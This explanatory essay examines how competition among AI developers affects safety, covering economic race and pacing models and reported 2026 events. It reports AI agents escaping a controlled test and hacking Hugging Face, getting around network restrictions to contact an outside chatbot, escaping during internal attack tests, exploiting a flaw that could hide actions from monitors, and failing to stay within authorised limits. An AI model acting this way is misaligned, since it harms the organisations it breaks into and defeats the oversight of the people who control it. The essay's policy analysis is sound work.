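Suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that built it, but has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 200. Building it is worth 60 − 80, or −20, on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build it and would get 0. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out gets −80. A firm that joins has an even chance of coming first and gets 30 − 80, or −50, so it joins, since it would suffer from the disaster either way.

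Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which all firms race like this, even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, Wioletta Dziuda says of such firms that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article suggests this is why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. The same reasoning also helps explain why they might sincerely support rules that slow everyone down.

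In this example, whether the extra firm should join depends on how much danger it adds. If its entry raised the chance of disaster from 40 to 60 percent, joining would be worth 20 − 120, or −100, and the firm would do better to stay out. An executive who says that somebody else will build AGI anyway is therefore claiming both that rivals will continue and that one more competitor won't make them much more reckless.

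The model suggests that the second claim may be wrong. Suppose an industry has 100,000 chips, and a single firm would use 40,000 of them for speed and 60,000 for safety. If five firms had 20,000 chips each, they might each use 14,000 for speed to avoid falling behind. The industry would have only 30,000 chips for safety. AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to cause a disaster.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. When there are few firms, they spend some of the extra resources on safety and the chance of disaster falls. In a market above the critical size, the chance rises. Limits on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in a small market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also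 help by giving private firms a reason to be more careful.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about extra competitors. In this model, players can each go further with an unsafe activity to win a prize, without knowing at what point it becomes catastrophic. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If this model is closer to the truth, merging five developers into two would not help, and it would matter more who the most reckless developer was.

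### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Developers also decide when to release a product they have already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision for two firms. Each can release an AI product now, which shows everyone whether it is safe, or test it privately and release it in the next period. If only one firm releases now and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival enters later. A firm that releases an unsafe product has to pay compensation but can withdraw the product before it does further harm.

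Suppose a safe product earns its maker $100 million per period, an unsafe one costs its maker $450 million, and each firm's product has an independent 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases its product untested loses $10 million on average, because 80 percent of $100 million is $80 million and 20 percent of $450 million is $90 million. If tests would find any fault, the firms would earn the most in total by waiting to release until they had tested.

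But suppose a firm that releases first keeps 70 percent of the market. If both products are safe, which happens 64 percent of the time, it earns $70 million in the second period instead of $50 million. This adds $12.8 million on average, more than the $10 million loss, so both firms release immediately. They then split the market from the start with no advantage to either, and each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had waited.

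Fear of missing out can also lead firms to release early when the advantage is smaller. If the first firm keeps only 60 percent, moving first adds $6.4 million, which isn't enough to justify a $10 million loss. But if a firm expects its rival to release now, it would lose $5 million by releasing too, because they would share the market, and $6.4 million by waiting. Both firms waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both releasing early.

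Firms are more likely to release early when their products share weaknesses. If the first firm keeps 65 percent and the faults are independent, moving first adds $9.6 million, slightly too little to cause a race. If both firms rely on similar technology, so that their products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both are safe rises to 80 percent. Moving first then adds $12 million, and both firms release early. Distillation and shared open-weight models could have this effect because they spread a model's faults along with its capabilities.

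Similar products can also make firms wait too long, because each can learn from the other's mistakes. Suppose again that both products are safe or both are unsafe, but that tests miss one fault in five. An unsafe product costs $600 million, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. A firm that releases first earns $8 million on average, while a rival that waits to see the result earns $32 million. If both wait and rely on tests, each earns $18.4 million. Each firm would like the other to go first, so both wait and earn $36.8 million together, instead of the $40 million they would earn if one went first.

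This kind of waiting costs the firms money but could benefit the public. When an unsafe product would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for neither firm to release in the first period. Their argument for early release as a useful experiment also depends on being able to withdraw the product, and withdrawal would come too late if a system had already caused an irreversible disaster.

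### When buyers pay for safety

Competition among the firms that buy AI can increase spending on safety too. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider that sells a model to several rival businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a trip, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the provider can pay for extra safety training.

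Suppose better training would cost an agency $30,000, save it $20,000 in accident costs, and let it lower its prices, which would win another $20,000 of profit from its rivals. The agency pays for the training because it gains $40,000, even though the industry gains only $20,000. By Tsoy's formula, when five firms sell moderately similar products, each gains about 2.3 times as much from lowering its own costs as the industry does. Competition therefore usually leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

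The provider may still spend too little on safety. Suppose a safer model would be worth an extra $10,000 to each of five agencies, but the provider can collect only 40 percent of that through its fees. The provider would earn $20,000, so it wouldn't do safety work that cost $30,000, even though the work would be worth $50,000 to the agencies. With ten agencies, it would earn $40,000 and do the work.

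More buyers raise the provider's safety spending, but fiercer competition between them may not. If the provider charges per token, it spends less on safety as the buyers' products become more similar. It spends more when it charges a subscription, because subscriptions don't discourage use and let it collect more of the value. Each buyer also earns less as more buyers enter, so it has less reason to invest in safety. In a small market, adding buyers can lower total safety investment until the provider's spending grows enough to reverse the fall.

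Tsoy also briefly considers competition between providers, and suggests that it would lower the fees buyers pay without changing how much anyone spends on safety, as long as buyers can't switch providers easily. If they could switch freely, price competition would eliminate the profit providers need to recover the cost of safety work, and they would leave the market.

These conclusions apply to ordinary mistakes such as bad advice and offensive language. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model isn't evidence against the warning about races to build a system that could harm everyone.

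### Why the models disagree

Three assumptions explain much of the difference between these results.

| | Who suffers from an accident? | Can buyers see how safe a product is? | Does safety slow a firm down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every developer equally | The model has no buyers | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | The firm and the public | Only after release | Yes, because testing delays release |
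| Tsoy | The firms that buy AI | Yes | No, it only costs money |

If a disaster harms everyone, a follower can't protect itself by staying out of the race. Suppose that in the first example a disaster ruined only the developer that caused it. The follower would then get 0.2 whether the leader succeeded or failed, so it would undercut the leader only if winning were worth more than 0.2. The leader could therefore raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.4. Some developers would still take risks, but they would have less reason to race a careless rival, since they could let it fail.

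Even a firm without rivals may release an untested product if outsiders bear some of the harm. In the example from Choi and colleagues, if an unsafe product cost its maker $200 million instead of $450 million, an untested release would earn $40 million on average, and a monopolist would choose it too. They calculate that a firm should pay for half the harm if customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns. This would align the firms' combined interests with the public's, but a large first-mover advantage could still lead them to release too early, and no firm could pay half the cost of a global catastrophe.

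Buyers reward safety only if they can recognise it. Suppose one chatbot gives bad advice once in 1,000 conversations and another does so once in 200. A travel agency that can't tell them apart won't pay extra for the safer one, so providers have little reason to make their chatbots safer. Agencies would probably notice frequent mistakes after a few months. They would learn much less about a rare failure that could cause a disaster, so competition for their business would do little to prevent it.

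The effect of competition also depends on how much safety slows development. In the first example, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the follower would have to lower its safety twice as far to overtake the leader, and the leader could raise its own safety from 0.25 to 0.5. If it reduced speed by a quarter of a unit or less, the leader could be completely safe.

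Some safety work barely slows developers down. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to do it. But months of testing before a release give a rival time to get ahead. A race could therefore make chatbots more reliable while leaving developers less time to find out whether their next model is dangerous.

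## Has competition changed how developers treat safety?

The evidence so far on whether competition has changed how developers treat safety is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development, partly because its rivals might not pause too. Later that year OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work without waiting for the others.

### Which figures are public

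Developers publish very little of the data needed to show that competition lowers safety investment. A researcher would have to know how much each developer spends on safety, how many people and chips it assigns to the work, how long it tests each model and how often it delays a release, then check whether those numbers fall when a rival gets closer.

The largest gap in the public evidence is safety spending. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, but there is no public figure for how much went to safety. A published total for safety spending could also mislead. If a developer doubled its safety budget from $100 million to $200 million while its whole research budget grew from $1 billion to $4 billion, it could truthfully say it had doubled its spending on safety, even though safety's share had fallen from 10 to 5 percent.

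Staff numbers are hard to interpret even when they leak. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Neither account shows whether fewer people were assessing these risks.

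In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI. Fortune reported a year later, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never got that much. More recently, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a figure for monitoring, in which automated systems watch what a model does and raise an alarm. It puts the extra computing power needed at roughly 20 percent of what is used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the 20 percent applies only to the computing that is monitored. If a company spends $100 million on computing and monitors $30 million of that, monitoring adds $6 million, or 6 percent of its computing bill.

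OpenAI could probably publish more. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has disclosed that its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents by mid-August. OpenAI can evidently track costs in some detail.

The most direct sign of a decline is shorter testing time. In 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models. OpenAI has since automated many of its tests, so a shorter review might still cover as much. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so even a long review could miss a dangerous ability.

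Delays are easier to see than skipped tests, though companies choose which delays to announce. A developer may want people to know it postponed a model for safety reasons, but it usually doesn't want them to know it skipped a planned test. The public record therefore probably makes developers look more careful than they are.

Without data on spending, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of developers' budgets has risen or fallen. To measure the effect of competition, they would also have to estimate what each developer would have spent without rivals. For now, they can mostly judge developers by their written promises and by what they do when keeping a promise would hurt their business.

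### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the original version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

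Anthropic argues in its policy that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic accepts in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it weakened its promise because of a problem it expected.

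Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it still has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

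These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with weak protections is three weeks behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it doesn't have a significant lead and not every competitor is safe. In many of the theoretical models, developers take the most risks in close races like this one.

Anthropic must still publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to quietly decide to take risks, but they don't prevent that decision.

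The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, since Anthropic had earlier committed not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. If a company drops a promise when keeping it starts to look burdensome, rivals and governments have less reason to rely on its next one. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better, an argument that doesn't depend entirely on competition. Anthropic also says it had found fixed lists of required protections too rigid for future models.

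OpenAI made its own exception earlier, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

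The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards achieve little when criminals can use a rival's model instead. Suppose OpenAI's model blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, the rival's blocks 40 percent, and OpenAI lowers its own rate to 40 percent. If the same requests get past both models, the change doesn't help criminals, because those requests already succeed on the rival's model. But if the two models fail independently, a criminal who tries both succeeds with 62 percent of requests before the change and 84 percent after it.

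Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. One problem is that if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because of a careless rival, a third company with a similar clause can cite OpenAI to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's conditions limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. It doesn't appear to have used the clause so far, and it would have to announce publicly if it did.

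Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They note that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. They think competition puts developers at a disadvantage when they hold a model back. Anthropic gives much the same reason for no longer promising to hold models back.

### What developers held back in 2026

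Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. According to Constantin, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated the model's abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a separate model, Astra, had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. Models at that level need strong safeguards even during development.

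OpenAI responded by stopping some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Several other delays followed.

| What the developer held back | What led to it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
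| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got around network restrictions on 20 September | Up to 11 days |
| OpenAI: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
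| Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not known |

There is little public detail on the last two. Anthropic described its pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

OpenAI's August pause halted its largest training run, but smaller runs continued. The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but doesn't quantify them. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. Researchers may have moved to other work, in which case the pause slowed OpenAI's research less than it slowed its next release. OpenAI restarted the large run once it met the new requirements, and GPT-6 Astra came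 out on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the warning about its hacking ability.

The September pause covered more work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an OpenAI agent, asked to find some obscure information without internet access, found a way to reach an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. The automatic safety switch didn't work, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Rules OpenAI had announced about a month earlier, in August, required staff to pause suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

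OpenAI stopped the affected run first and later decided to pause the rest, so most of the work stopped for less than the 11 days reported by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had its own agents attack its defences, and some escaped and reached the internet. It fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

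In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still gives it as an example of a model the company was holding back. The paper also acknowledges that the new safety requirements slow releases.

### Did rivals use the time to gain ground?

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted at most 25 days in total. The median leader on Epoch's index has stayed in front for about seven weeks, so a developer that stopped completely for 25 days could lose around half of a typical lead. OpenAI didn't stop completely, so it should have lost less.

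The scores from early September don't show a clear loss. Astra scored 61 at release on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and trailed Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3, as Willison notes. Four days later Artificial Analysis changed its index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place. Astra did much better than Sol on several hacking tests, so the result depends heavily on which skills an index measures.

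These scores also don't show what rivals did during the pause. Developers had begun work on the models released in September well before August, so any advantage they gained would probably show up in later releases. Anthropic had also paused some of its own training that summer, so it is a poor example of a rival that kept training at full speed. Nobody has published the training schedules that would settle the question.

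OpenAI's leaders were thinking about other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at the August briefing, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said it was urgent to prepare for similar advances outside the company. Altman said the industry should agree on shared safety standards, but OpenAI acted before there was any agreement. The joint calls to slow down and the White House accord on AI came in September, too late to explain the August pause.

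### Other reasons for caution and haste

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's training pauses is a security failure. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has to fix its systems whether or not it has rivals. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might have grounds to sue. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave if the danger were still hypothetical, or if a disaster would harm everyone and leave nobody able to collect damages.

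Other developers had similar accidents. Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its hacking tests, mostly by one Anthropic model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Competition may have contributed by pushing developers to train capable agents before building secure places to test them. But agents had also become better at escaping, and a developer without competitors might have underestimated them too.

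OpenAI's framework also required it to slow down once Astra might have reached the critical level, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out. This is some evidence that a written promise can influence a company in a close race. OpenAI began rewriting the framework the same month, saying it needed broader safeguards, so the promise may be different next time.

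Regulation gives companies another reason to keep such promises. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices match that law and the EU's code of practice. The law could also encourage companies to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their promises. Anthropic's change came less than two months after the law took effect, but Anthropic gives competition as its main reason and says it deals with the law's requirements in separate documents.

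Planned share sales can make a company more or less cautious about safety. Investors want growth, which favours early releases and fewer promises to pause, but they also dislike scandals. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, an accident that lowered its value by 1 percent would cost its owners $14 billion. By comparison, two weeks of its revenue came to about $1.5 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI also kept selling its existing models during the August pause, so even an owner who cared only about money could have supported the pause.

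GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over internal test results, and the model had been involved in no known accident outside the company. OpenAI may still have been protecting its reputation, since another accident so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been especially damaging. It also still had a new product to sell, because it released GPT-6.1 Terra, its cheaper model for office work, in October.

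## Can rivals slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Later that year, developers held back some of their own work, mostly after accidents. Pacing means slowing down before an accident so that safety work can keep up, and each developer gives up much less by doing so if its rivals slow down too.

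### What the parties promised in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

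Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask for the means to slow down later. They don't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and all of them could go on working at full speed.

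Amodei went further in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that developers coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

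On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gan points out that it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

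The United States and China took a smaller step by agreeing to talk, which doesn't oblige either government to slow down. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

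None of these four efforts originally required anyone to develop AI more slowly. The firmest promise related to the pace of development is the one about evaluators. It matters because rivals find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress.

### When two firms would hold back by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed.

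There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove this danger at once, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and the threshold rises at half that speed. Each firm then gains about 10 percent a year if both race, and about 5 percent if both keep level with the threshold. If the yearly risk is the same however far above the threshold they go, the outcome depends on the size of that risk.

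| Yearly risk above the threshold | Possible equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Racing adds 5 points of growth a year, which is more than the risk takes away |
| 5–10% | Racing or pacing | Both firms earn more by pacing, but neither gains by slowing if its rival will always race |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | A leader gains by waiting at the threshold, even if its rival will go on racing |

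The 10 percent cutoff comes from what a leader loses by waiting. A leader that spends a year at the threshold gives up half a year of full-speed progress, worth about 10 percent of its later profits, but avoids a year of danger.

In the middle row, the firms face the same kind of problem as in a stag hunt. If the risk is 7.5 percent a year and the firms discount future money by 15 percent, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing 8 times. They can keep pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other speeds up.

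In the top row, both firms would still race at a risk of 4 percent a year, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. This is worrying for everybody else, because the firms race by counting only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily.

Firms also have to start slowing down early enough. At a risk of 7.5 percent, they would wait up to about two years for safety to catch up with what they had already built. If safety needed longer than that, they would race on, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and would face the risk the whole time.

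Faster safety research helps because it shortens the wait and reduces what firms give up by staying at the threshold. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a risk of 7.5 percent.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers use their best models privately before releasing them, so a rival may not notice for months that a firm has sped up. When Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps much of that lead afterwards.

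An agreement can survive a longer delay when the risk is higher. With the same profit figures, the formula gives a limit of about six years if the risk is 7.5 percent a year, but only about one year if it is 5.5 percent, just above the point where pacing becomes possible. If profits, discounting and risk all moved ten times as fast, those limits would shrink to about seven and a half months and five weeks. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than 20 percent a year, so the shorter limits may be more realistic. If the risk is high enough, hidden progress doesn't matter, because each firm wants to hold back anyway.

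This is the best argument for Amodei's evaluators. An outsider who reports on unreleased models shortens the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to such reports. The Accord's auditors would help less, because the companies don't have to publish the results, and rivals can't use an audit they never see to decide whether to speed up.

### Stopping for good

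In *Racing to Ruin*, which the same authors finished two months earlier, a firm that stops developing AI can never start again. The danger comes only from developing AI, not from using it, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

Suppose another month of development raises a firm's profits by 5 percent and lowers its rival's by 3 percent, and the risk of disaster grows with each month. Two firms that advance together gain only 2 percent a month, so they would do best to stop when the monthly risk reached 2 percent. But each continues until the risk reaches 5 percent, because until then another month would be worth the risk if its rival stood still. At 5 percent, one firm can safely stop, because its rival will see this, have nothing more to gain by continuing, and stop too.

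With perfect information, the firms can therefore stop without a contract, though later than would be best for both. If news of a stop travels too slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still racing. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain, though there may also be equilibria in which both firms stop.

The firms also need some trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might face a reckless rival that will never stop. In their sample case, the risk is twice what a firm gains from developing further, and a firm takes two periods on average to notice that the other has stopped. By their formulas, the firms always race to disaster if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, two rational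 firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows. These thresholds are low because the risk in the example is high, and the firms would need more trust if the risk were lower.

Real pauses are closer to the reversible kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. For example, OpenAI restarted its largest training run within weeks of pausing it. A developer that can restart gives up less by pausing, but its rivals have less reason to believe the pause will last.

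### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan tries to measure how much a common rule would change. He models three American developers during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

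| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

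A share of 0.06 percent is less severe than it sounds because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. By month 69, the developers would have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start. But it is doubtful that anyone would keep building data centres at that rate during a six-year slowdown.

The second row removes the hazard externality from the race, and the third removes the contest for the prize. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. One point on his scale is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe when risks are small. A racing developer demands a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from impatience for the money, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest. Under a common rule, the developer demands only the 0.25 points for impatience.

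The contest's share of the catastrophe risk depends on which force Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The forces strengthen each other because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same gain in speed.

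One careful developer can't do much alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what it would be if the same rule applied to all three.

Open publication would do far more if every developer published its findings immediately. All three would slow to the pace of the common rule, and the contest would disappear. Each developer would have to weigh the whole danger against its own gain, because its research would advance everyone's models. Real publication falls well short of this ideal. A developer that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, one that keeps some research private still has a reason to hurry, and foreign developers can read whatever the others publish. Most open-weight releases are even further from the ideal because they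 don't explain everything a developer has learned.

The Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because a developer with good auditors still gains just as much from arriving early. It could still reduce the danger. If audits led every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would race harder, spending 75 percent on research, but the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, slightly lower than if one developer almost stopped. But the Accord doesn't require that increase, and the model can't be used to predict how well the audits will work.

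### How far to trust the figures

Gan took the most important numbers, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three developers, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These numbers are the group's judgements, not measurements. He assumed that the prize is worth half the industry's final value and that developers spend half their computing power on research when they race.

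He then chose the strength of the contest to make the model produce that 50 percent share. He attributed to the contest whatever impatience and the hazard externality couldn't explain, so its 7.5 points are partly a result of the method. The model also assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the period, although current developers depend on that income to pay for their next AI models.

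The calibration fails for some reasonable inputs. No strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable risks, though he argues that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than average. Someone who believes the survey figures should expect developers to hurry even without a contest, because the danger is too small to make them wait.

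The model still works if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, and a common rule then cuts that chance to about 4 percent. But in this case the contest accounts for only 44 percent of the difference on average. So the conclusion that developers race faster than they would under a common rule is better supported than the claim that the contest is the main reason.

### Would an agreement protect the leaders?

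A pact between the largest firms in an industry looks a lot like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's view that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Gan replies that an agreement on research differs from one on prices. A price cartel sells less and charges more. Developers that cut research from 50 percent of their computing power to almost nothing could raise the share that serves customers from 45 percent to about 95 percent. That might lower the price of existing models, though customers would wait longer for better ones. His model has no prices, so it doesn't show that customers would gain overall. American guidance already lets regulators weigh the benefits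 of some joint standards against their harm to competition, but Gan doesn't claim that an exemption for pacing would be harmless.

The design of the rule probably matters more than its legal form. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, only the leader waits, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A rule like that would reduce the leader's advantage and shift some of the leader's profit to buyers, as in the manufacturer's example when the weaker rival improved its product.

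A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leader's advantage for years, and a newcomer could never catch up. Followers and customers who want a share of the gains therefore have good reason to support limits at the frontier and oppose limits on those behind it. Leaders have the opposite interest, so an agreement they write themselves deserves suspicion.

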